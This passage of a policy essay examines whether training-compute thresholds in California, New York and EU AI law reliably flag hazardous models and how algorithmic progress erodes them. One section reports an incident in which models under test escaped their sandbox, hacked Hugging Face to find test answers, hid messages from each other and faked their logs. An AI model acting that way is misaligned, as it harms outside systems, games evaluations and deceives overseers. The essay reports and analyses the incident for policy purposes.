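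*Transformer*'s essay answers this well by asking what would replace the filter. Someone has to choose which models to evaluate, because evaluating all of them would be ruinous for start-ups and mostly a waste of time. In the example cohort, the strict cut-off leaves 65 models to examine instead of 1,000. Other easily measured signs are worse, according to the essay, because they track performance less closely and many, such as the number of users, are unavailable until after release. So even a rather leaky filter can be worth having. How leaky it is depends partly on what counts as training compute.

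### How to count the operations

Training compute is usually estimated with a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to correct each parameter takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, an outsider who counts all of them will overestimate its compute eightfold.

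The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. But training runs reach only part of the advertised speed, and outsiders have to guess how much. They also have to guess the number format, which matters because the same chip typically does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

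Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, for three reasons. Scaling laws describe the effect of pretraining compute only. In the cases Heim and Koessler knew of, fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most about 14%, except for a small robotics model, where it added about 200%. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often at other companies, so someone would have to keep updating the count.

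Legislators chose a broader count than Heim and Koessler. The American laws include post-training, and Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes activities meant to improve a model before release, among them synthetic data generation, in which developers use one model to write training text for another. These choices can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. If a model uses 9 × 10^25 operations in pretraining, fine-tuning that adds 1% brings the total to 9.1 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. Fine-tuning that adds 14% brings it to 1.03 × 10^26, and California's law applies. Under Heim and Koessler's method, the model would stay below the threshold in both cases.

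A compute count that excludes post-training can understate a model's capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model with 10^25 operations of pretraining could then perform like one with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They suggest that regulators allow for this by lowering the threshold by about an order of magnitude instead of trying to count the extra operations.

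They also note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they aren't worried about it. The compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a 30% error amounts to roughly ten weeks of growth. That reasoning is reasonable for a trend but less reassuring for a particular model near the threshold, where the same error could change whether the developer has a legal duty.

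Outsiders' errors are much larger than 30%. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of this kind on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations of pretraining. In December 2026, a statement from Anthropic led him to revise it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) contains both sets of assumptions, and the last two rows below come from multiplying out each set.

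| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Together, these two modest changes cut the total by a factor of four and move the model from above the American threshold to below it. The number of parameters affects the total twice, because Nesov also bases the amount of training text on it.

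Suppose that outside estimates are right on average and that their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so most estimates are within a factor of two of the true figure. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations would then have a 37% chance of being estimated above a threshold of 10^26. The chance falls to 9% at 4 × 10^25 and 1% at 2 × 10^25. Outside estimates are therefore good enough to spot a model far above or below the threshold, but a regulator needs the developer's own records for a model close to it.

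### Frontier models below the American line

Nesov changed his mind because of a statement that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, posted on X on 4 December 2026. McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, and that many had used considerably less. He did not name the models or give their compute totals. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported the statement the next day in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

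This is the best public evidence so far that the American threshold misses models it was meant to catch. Legislators chose a number that no model on the market had reached in 2023, assuming that the most capable models would soon exceed it. By 2026, one of the leading companies was advancing the frontier with models below it, largely because of better training methods. *Transformer*'s argument that the most advanced models are also the biggest may still hold within each generation, but a fixed threshold works only if the most advanced models are above it.

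McCandlish was talking about capability in general, so his statement doesn't prove that any *hazardous* model is below the compute threshold. But Anthropic has doubts about its current models in biology and treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds, so a hazardous model below the compute threshold is likely enough to worry about. If any of those models used less than 10^26 operations, it may be a false negative.

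We can only guess which models are below the threshold. Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions. He expects the strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to be above it, probably along with Opus 5.5, and some of the other Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, to be below it. If he is right, the threshold sorts Anthropic's models fairly well and misses mainly the second tier. If Opus 5.5 is below it, the threshold misses a model that Anthropic itself guards because it might help people make weapons.

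It is also unclear what Anthropic's figure counts, and a model could be under 10^26 operations by the company's count but over it by a regulator's. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that his figure includes post-training, but ifeng reported it as the compute for a single training run. California counts the original run plus later changes, so the total for a model built by further training an older one includes the older model's operations. Nesov thinks Anthropic trains some of its models this way. The EU's recital would also count the computation used to generate synthetic data.

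The immediate effect under California's law is smaller than it seems, because if Anthropic has even one model above the line, it is still a frontier developer and must still have a published risk framework. For a model below the line, it escapes only the duties attached to each frontier model, such as the report at release. Nothing McCandlish said suggests that the European threshold of 10^25 operations missed a model, since a model can use considerably less than 10^26 and still be well above 10^25.

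It also casts doubt on the premise that outsiders can check the figure. They can in principle, but in practice people who follow the subject closely learned from a post on X that they had been wrong by a factor of several, and they still can't say which models the post was about. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread concluded that secret training projects would be easier than planners had assumed.

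A compute threshold can also miss specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shape of proteins. These typically need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, according to Heim and Koessler. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and by July 2024 one model was thought to have crossed it. The state laws have only the general threshold. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is the right measure for such tools, since data quality matters much more for them and so many people could afford to train one.

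An expert report for California in June 2025 found fixed thresholds prone to both kinds of error, being too narrow and too broad at once, as the law firm Farella Braun + Martel summarised it. A small model that helps someone design malware might escape scrutiny, while a large one that only analyses business data might attract it. The drafters of California's SB 53 nevertheless excluded foundation models that don't meet the compute threshold. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists this exclusion among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

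### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on two advanced models, one released and one not, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated the test from the internet and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke into its systems to look for them. Between 9 and 13 July they took 17,600 hacking actions, according to a press account quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on 10 August.

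Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, even though it looked like the kind of event California's law was for, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow's office receives the incident reports.

It would be easy to take this as a failure of the compute threshold, and it almost certainly wasn't one. Snow was talking about the threshold for reporting an incident. He didn't say which clause the hack had failed to satisfy, but the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", the kind that developers must report, makes it possible to work out. It has four parts:

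- theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

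The first three parts of the definition don't apply. Nobody stole the models' weights, and there is no report of anyone being hurt or of damage near the $1 billion that would count as catastrophic. OpenAI did lose control of its models in the ordinary sense, but the definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

The fourth clause comes closer to covering the episode. METR's investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving the developer. The state could answer that this happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to test hacking, and it is not obvious that it was also "designed to elicit" deception. It is also debatable whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's office evidently read the clause narrowly. A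 spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which again concerns the kind of incident and not the size of the model.

The break-in fell outside SB 53 because of the law's definition of harm and a narrow reading of its deception clause. An earlier bill supports this explanation. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The two bills differed in what a developer had to do and report once the law applied to it.

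Officials never discussed how much compute went into training the two models. All four parts of the definition require a frontier model, so if either model was trained with less than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold would have excluded its conduct as well. Before December, few people would have taken that possibility seriously for a leading company's best models.

Europe's compute threshold is ten times lower, so it is even less likely to keep the incident from being covered. The AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. It defines these by their results, which include death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. Whether a break-in at a software company qualifies is debatable. The act also applies mainly to models placed on the European market, and one of the two models was unreleased.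 Coverage in Europe therefore probably depends on similar questions about harm and deployment.

California has more or less accepted that the reporting rule was too narrow. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, said that California must ensure that it hears enough about serious incidents. Eight days later the state published its own review. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from testing environments, and the recommendations include wider incident reporting.

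The break-in is therefore of limited use as evidence about the compute threshold. If a hospital finds a patient through screening and then loses the file, that failure has no bearing on the test's sensitivity.

### False alarms

Counting false alarms should be easier than counting misses, since the flagged models are few and well known. In Heim and Koessler's list for July 2024, only one model available in the EU, Inflection AI's Inflection-2, had officially been reported as above 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders estimated that GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 were also above it, and there may have been a few more. No model had officially been reported as above 10^26 FLOP.

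If hazard is defined absolutely, all four named models were probably false alarms. *Transformer*'s essay from the same year takes it as known that GPT-4 could not design a biological weapon, and says that asking it such questions produced little more than a Google search would. Some developers had reported that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Heim and Koessler, a little more cautiously, thought that models of that size might already show warning signs and that governments might want to check the developers' claims themselves.

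The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which were among the most capable in the world, had them almost by definition. The positive predictive value of the EU's compute threshold in July 2024 was therefore about 0% if "hazardous" means able to help cause a catastrophe, and at least 50% among the four named models if it means being at the frontier.

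The EU's act was not yet in force in July 2024, so these false positives placed no burden on developers under it. Even under a law in force, some false positives may be worthwhile, because people can be confident that a model is harmless only after someone has examined it. Unlike the American definition, the EU's act also lets developers contest its presumption, so a false positive can be corrected.

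False flags are harder to identify among more recent models. The largest public laboratory trial found that the leading models of mid-2025 gave novices no significant benefit, but its results were too imprecise to clear those models. Anthropic can't clear its current models either. Failure to clear a model doesn't make its flag a true positive, but it would be rash to count the flag as a false positive.

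### What the evidence supports

The December disclosure leaves the threshold's sensitivity very uncertain, as an invented example shows. Suppose Anthropic released ten models in 2026, six below 10^26 operations and four above, which fits McCandlish's "most". If only the four largest are hazardous, the threshold's sensitivity is 100%. If the two strongest of the smaller models are also hazardous, it is four out of six, or 67%. If all ten are hazardous, it is 40%. It could be lower only if some smaller models are more dangerous than some larger ones. So for one company's releases, the sensitivity of the American threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 100%.

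If both laws count operations in the same way, the European threshold of 10^25 is at least as sensitive as the American threshold of 10^26, because every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25. Nothing disclosed so far shows a hazardous general-purpose model below 10^25, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because hardly anyone tests models that small for dangerous capabilities.

Specificity depends mostly on which harmless models one includes. Suppose ten models were above the European threshold in mid-2024 and all of them were harmless. The threshold's specificity would be 99% in a population of 1,000 harmless models, but 75% if the population included only the 40 most serious general-purpose models of the time. The American threshold flagged no models then, so its specificity was 100%, which tells us little about how well it works.

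The example cohort's 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity fall within these ranges, but so do many other pairs, including some that would make the threshold close to useless for finding the most worrying models. To narrow the ranges, developers would have to disclose each model's compute total, counted by the same method, and evaluators would have to test some of the models below the threshold as thoroughly as those above it. McCandlish's statement is the most informative disclosure yet from a leading developer, but it doesn't include a compute total for any model.

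## How algorithmic progress wears a compute threshold down

A regulator who knew a threshold's exact sensitivity would still have to measure it again a year later, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. They clean their training text, adjust the design of the model and copy what worked at other companies. Nearly every estimate shows that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of training compute produces, is rising fast. If a law fixes the threshold at a set number of operations, the models just below it therefore become more capable each year, as do the models above it.

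### The arithmetic of decay

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency triples in a year, a run of 10^26 operations at the end of that year does the work of 3 × 10^26 at the beginning. Suppose a model becomes hazardous once its effective compute reaches some level H, and efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years, the smallest run that can produce a hazardous model is:

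required compute = H ÷ g^t

With H at 10^26 and g at 3, training a hazardous model requires 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A threshold fixed at 10^26 misses every hazardous model trained with fewer operations than that. The European threshold of 10^25 starts missing hazardous models after about 25 months.

Real models would not all become hazardous at the same size, since some developers waste computation and others are thrifty. So let the compute of hazardous models follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (base 10), with a mean of 26.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The middle hazardous model then takes about 3 × 10^26 operations, and two thirds of them lie within a factor of four of that. The share above 10^26 is:

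sensitivity after t years = Φ((26.5 − t × log10(g) − 26) ÷ 0.6)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. At the start, z is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, and the sensitivity is 80%, as in the example cohort. If efficiency triples each year and developers use the whole gain to make their training runs smaller, the curve shifts down by 0.48 a year. Even if nobody evades or amends the law, sensitivity falls to 52% after one year, 22% after two and 6% after three.

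The mean of 26.5 is invented, but the width of the curve has some support. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After adjusting for compute, release date and developer, they found that a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. If those differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.63 on the same scale.

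The level H can also move. Heim and Koessler note that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because society may get better at stopping attacks, and a model would then need more capability to be dangerous. If better defences doubled the effective compute needed for harm each year while efficiency tripled, the training run needed to reach H would shrink by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and sensitivity after two years would be 60% instead of 22%. If attackers became more numerous or more skilled, H would fall and the threshold would wear down faster.

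### Leaders and followers

Leading companies have mostly used their efficiency gains to train better models rather than to shrink their training runs, and they have also bought more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A company whose runs grow at that rate stays above a fixed threshold however efficient its training becomes. With efficiency also tripling each year, its effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year.

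The position is different for a follower, such as a company that can afford 2 × 10^25 operations and never gets a bigger budget. If efficiency triples each year, it reaches an effective compute of 10^26 in about 18 months. Cheaper chips shorten that time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by a research institute that tracks AI development, assumes that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. At that rate, the follower gets there in 14 months with a run of 2.7 × 10^25 operations, little more than a quarter of what would trigger the American laws.

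Overall sensitivity depends on who trains the hazardous models. After two years in the illustrative model, the threshold flags nearly all of the leaders' hazardous models and 22% of the followers'. Sensitivity is therefore 61% if leaders train half of the hazardous models and 38% if they train a fifth. The followers' share will probably grow, because they can train such models only once efficiency improves.

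Leading developers don't always use the gain to train larger models either. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 operations. An earlier hint came in the summer of 2025 from xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations and, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, had more pretraining data than any previous model. People did not judge it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some suspected that it lacked their algorithmic improvements.

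One of the rivals was OpenAI's GPT-5. Anson Ho, who has worked on several of the main efficiency studies, notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. GPT-5's compute was about 10^26 operations, right on the American threshold. If a fivefold gain in a month were a trend, efficiency would grow more than 200 million times a year, and Ho doubts that the comparison reflects genuine progress. A more sensible reading is that companies differ a great deal in efficiency at any one moment, so two models of similar ability can easily end up on opposite sides of a compute threshold.

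### Too few models, or too many

Whether a fixed threshold flags too few models or too many depends on what "hazardous" means. Under the absolute definition, suppose the specified ability to do harm takes 3 × 10^26 operations today, and ten models exceed the 10^26 threshold, four of them above 3 × 10^26. The threshold catches every hazardous model, but six of its ten flags are false alarms. A year later, efficiency has tripled and the same ability takes 10^26 operations. If developers train ten new models of the same sizes, all ten are hazardous, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 40% to 100%. From then on, the threshold misses hazardous models just below it, and it misses more each year, so its sensitivity falls.

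Under the relative definition, a model counts as hazardous if it was trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. As spending rises, old models drop out of the hazardous group but stay above the threshold. Epoch AI's median forecast is that 235 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, but that only 11 models released that year will be within a factor of ten of the largest run. The threshold would catch all 11, but its positive predictive value would be about 5%.

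Critics of compute thresholds often switch between these definitions. In one essay, the Center for Data Innovation complains that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon capture a couple of hundred, which is an objection only if most of them are harmless. It also warns that efficient training will let risky models escape the threshold, which assumes that the capabilities that count as dangerous stay fixed as the frontier advances. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, consistently takes the absolute view. He wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, and argues that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below a threshold, governments must lower it.

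No single change to the threshold can resolve both complaints. Under an absolute definition, 200 flagged models in 2030 might be 200 dangerous models. The regulator would then need more staff, and a higher threshold would only hide the problem. Heim and Koessler give a more practical reason for raising it. As capable models become cheaper to train, rules written for large companies will apply to start-ups and academics too. That is a fair concern about cost, but it doesn't affect whether the flags are correct.

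Heim and Koessler read the EU's relative definition as referring to a moving frontier, because its drafters would have named a date if they had meant the frontier of a particular year. On that reading, the EU's threshold should rise over time. The American laws define catastrophe in absolute terms, so their threshold should fall to keep covering models with the same abilities. If the EU raised its threshold fivefold each year and California cut its own to a third, the EU's threshold would overtake California's in about ten months.

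### How fast efficiency has grown

Most of these arguments start from a 2024 study by Ho and his colleagues, who used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to model how performance depended on a model's size, training data and date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which people usually round to threefold.

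The study covers only pretraining and is now dated, because its data end before companies began training models to reason at length. Ho has also criticized it, writing in his essay for Epoch AI that it implicitly assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

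Later researchers have used two main methods. The first is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls from model to model. This method is easy to understand but often relies on only a handful of models. Aaron Scher used it in 2025 and got a median estimate of a 16-fold fall per year. The second method, which the 2024 study used, is to fit a statistical model. This uses more of the data but gives wrong estimates if the assumed relationship is wrong. Whitfill and two colleagues estimated a 3-fold fall per year, with an interval from 2-fold to 40-fold.

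*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put scores from many benchmarks on a common scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. For Meta's openly published LLaMA models, efficiency grew about fivefold a year (interval 2 to 10). The researchers left out distilled models. They also assumed that gains were the same at every scale, because they had too little data to check.

Ho's best guess in 2026 was that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his estimate might easily change, so writing any of these figures into a statute would be unwise.

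Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024 as methods spread across the industry. That is a little over threefold a year, close to the old estimate. But this rate describes the average model, and false negatives come from unusually efficient ones. Among major developers, the smallest model able to reach a modest score needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than in January 2023. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold.

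Compute still mattered most for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of these models' performance to their large training runs. A compute threshold can therefore reliably identify the most capable model of its day but sort the models just behind it poorly. The data end in March 2025, so they can't show whether this still held for the efficient models Anthropic released in 2026.

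Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, got around companies' secrecy by training models themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly documented model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations. Efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year. Better text accounted for a 12-fold gain over the whole period and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. Their rate may be lower than Ho's mainly because their models were tiny. They also note that their tests were easy and that they did not study text written by other models.

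### Whether small developers share the gains

The 2024 study's rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain over 2012–2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed innovations from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations were worth less than a factor of two, and all those tested were worth less than a factor of ten combined.

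The missing gains seem to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a series of LSTMs, the design they replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The changes that help models of any size add up to about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year.

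The table shows the illustrative model's results for a range of these rates, again assuming that developers use the whole gain to make their training runs smaller. Sensitivity starts at 80% in every row.

| Yearly gain | Basis for the rate | Sensitivity after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09× | Gundlach and colleagues, gains available at any size | 78% | 76% |
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, small-scale training | 69% | 57% |
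| 3× | The 2024 study, rounded | 52% | 22% |
| 5× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, LLaMA models | 37% | 7% |
| 10× | Ho's guess for Epoch AI, including post-training | 20% | Under 1% |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers with small budgets gain little from new methods, so the threshold should wear down slowly for them. But models near 10^26 operations are among the largest anyone trains, and gains that depend on scale are greatest there. The decay may also come in jumps. If long periods of minor refinement are interrupted by rare changes of design, a threshold would stay nearly intact for years and then become useless within months. A smooth formula like H ÷ g^t would not predict such a sudden drop.

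There are good reasons to be cautious about this account. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended their results to a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, almost 8,000 times smaller than the American threshold. They did not run experiments on data, which Patel and Han found more important than model recipes. Ho adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

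The rate also depends on the ability in question. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well the best models could do on six benchmarks for a given pretraining budget. They used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of the benchmarks, a curve fitted to earlier models also described the later ones well, but in mathematical reasoning, the best achievable score for the same budget kept rising. A threshold aimed at dangers that resemble the four stable tasks might last for years. Finding flaws in software seems closer to mathematics, so a threshold aimed at it might wear down sooner.

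### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher", is another way to make a capable model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the student would need 9 × 10^24, which is below both the European and American thresholds. Language models have changed a great deal since DistilBERT, so the ratio is only a guide.

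Distillation makes it easier for developers to match a teacher model than to surpass it. The first model with a new dangerous ability will therefore still tend to be large, and a compute threshold has a decent chance of flagging it. The threshold then misses smaller student models that later acquire the same ability. Each of these students is a false negative under an absolute definition, but under a relative definition they no longer count once the frontier has moved on.

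The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a small model from a large one, including pruning, which deletes the less useful parameters, and quantization, which stores parameters less precisely. The American laws probably handle these better than they handle distillation, because they add the compute used for later changes to the original run's total. A pruned model therefore arguably keeps the total of the model it came from, while a distilled student model trained from scratch starts at zero.

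The clause on distilled models that New York dropped from its RAISE Act would have let a regulator flag a model for being distilled from a large one, as well as for being large itself. Dropping it can only have reduced sensitivity, although nobody knows by how much. There is still a reasonable case for dropping it, because developers distil models to summarise emails and sort customer complaints, and a rule that covered every model distilled from a frontier model would flag a lot of those. A narrower clause, limited to distilled models that keep most of the original's ability, would have avoided many of these false alarms, but someone would have had to test the models first.

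Reinforcement learning can also weaken a compute threshold. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models, which developers had trained this way, gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the compute. In the illustrative model, if developers use a single tenfold gain to make training runs smaller, sensitivity falls from 80% to 20%. The real effect on the legal thresholds should be smaller, because the laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning and the estimate comes from subjects where the method works especially well.

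Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to think, and a count of training compute leaves that out. A model that gives a harmless answer after ten seconds might give a dangerous one to a user who pays for hours of computation, so an evaluator would have to state how much thinking time the test allowed. But Barnett notes that if a model needs a great deal of computation to do serious harm, only someone with a large cluster of chips can use it that way, and governments can watch large clusters.

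Companies often train a model on far more text than is efficient, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run for millions of customers. This raises the training compute behind a given level of ability, so the threshold catches some models that would otherwise have stayed below it. Patel and Han put the excess at up to a hundredfold for frontier models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers spend ten to a hundred times more on training to make a model ten times cheaper to use.

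### Counting the models above the threshold

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would exceed various compute thresholds. Its researchers projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chips and the length of runs. They then assumed that the sizes of other models relative to the largest would be distributed much as they had been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed each threshold. The median forecast was that 10 models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The forecast for 2027 was 10 models in a less expansive scenario and 80 in a more expansive one.

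Evidence from 2026 suggests that the surge in large models is coming later than forecast. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list that runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above the European threshold but gives estimates above the American one for only two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. It labels the Opus 4 figure speculative, and Nesov's revised guess would put that model below the American threshold. Epoch AI's summary of its research, which links to survey data from July 2026, still names Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3, as forecast, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 operations by July 2026.

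Together with Anthropic's disclosure, these figures make the low scenario of about ten models look more likely than the median of thirty. This is far from certain, because companies publish fewer details of their training than they used to, and lists of known runs leave out undisclosed ones. The forecast also counts only separate training runs, so a regulator who treated each variant built on them as a model would get a higher number. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of the forecast because there was little evidence on how it affects investment. If companies have trained smaller models because methods improved, that omission may partly explain the shortfall.

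Algorithmic progress makes training compute harder to estimate. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, based on models whose compute is known. In its tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimates the compute of an unusually efficient model because the model scores well for the compute it used. Epoch AI declined to estimate one of Google's models this way because the model was newer than the others and the method would have overstated its compute. If efficiency triples in a year, estimates based on year-old models are three times too high. A threshold can therefore lose sensitivity while outside estimates still place the models it misses well above it.

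### Moving the threshold

The simplest remedy is to revise the threshold on a schedule. Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether it needs to change, but California's recommendations come only once a year. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold is up to three times too high when a recommendation arrives, and up to nine times too high if the legislature takes another year to act. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases, so it would rule out lowering the threshold.

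The European Commission has more freedom. The act requires it to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding. Better chips make 10^26 operations cheaper, so more companies can afford them, but the lower cost doesn't make a model trained with that many operations more dangerous.

A threshold also cannot be lowered indefinitely. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls a thousandfold in a little over six years, which would take a threshold of 10^26 operations down to 10^23. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^23 would cost about $70,000. Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models above 10^23 operations by May 2025. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become unworkable eventually if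 progress continues, for instance once a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run, for example at a tenth of its size, much as some newborn-screening laboratories adjust their cut-offs to recent results. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25 operations, where the illustrative model gives a sensitivity of 91%. The number of flagged models would stay manageable, and if "hazardous" means close to the frontier, the rule is nearly perfect by definition. But it is the worst of the options if "hazardous" is defined in absolute terms, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for harm falls.

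The next table compares the rules after two years at three rates of algorithmic progress. It uses the absolute definition and assumes that developers of hazardous models use that progress to make their training runs smaller.

| Rule | Efficiency grows 1.57× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | 57% | 22% | Under 1% |
| Starts at 10^26 and falls threefold each year | 96% | 80% | 18% |
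| A tenth of the largest run, which grows fivefold each year | 5% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The falling threshold does best in every scenario, but it keeps its original sensitivity only if its schedule assumes the right rate of algorithmic progress. If progress is slower than expected, the threshold catches nearly all hazardous models but also flags many more harmless ones. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it catches only 18% of hazardous models, fewer than the fixed threshold catches when efficiency grows threefold a year.

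Tying the threshold to the largest training run also lets one company's spending change every other company's duties. One huge, inefficient run would raise the threshold for all of that company's rivals, including those with better models. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, a figure companies guard closely.

The remaining option is to write the law in units of effective compute. A developer would multiply its training compute by the gain in efficiency since a base year and compare the result with a fixed number. If the regulator publishes one multiplier for the whole industry, this has the same effect as lowering the compute threshold on a schedule, since C × g^t exceeds 10^26 exactly when C exceeds 10^26 ÷ g^t. One multiplier would also misstate the efficiency of individual companies. Mertens and colleagues found that, among developers of smaller models, some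 used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others.

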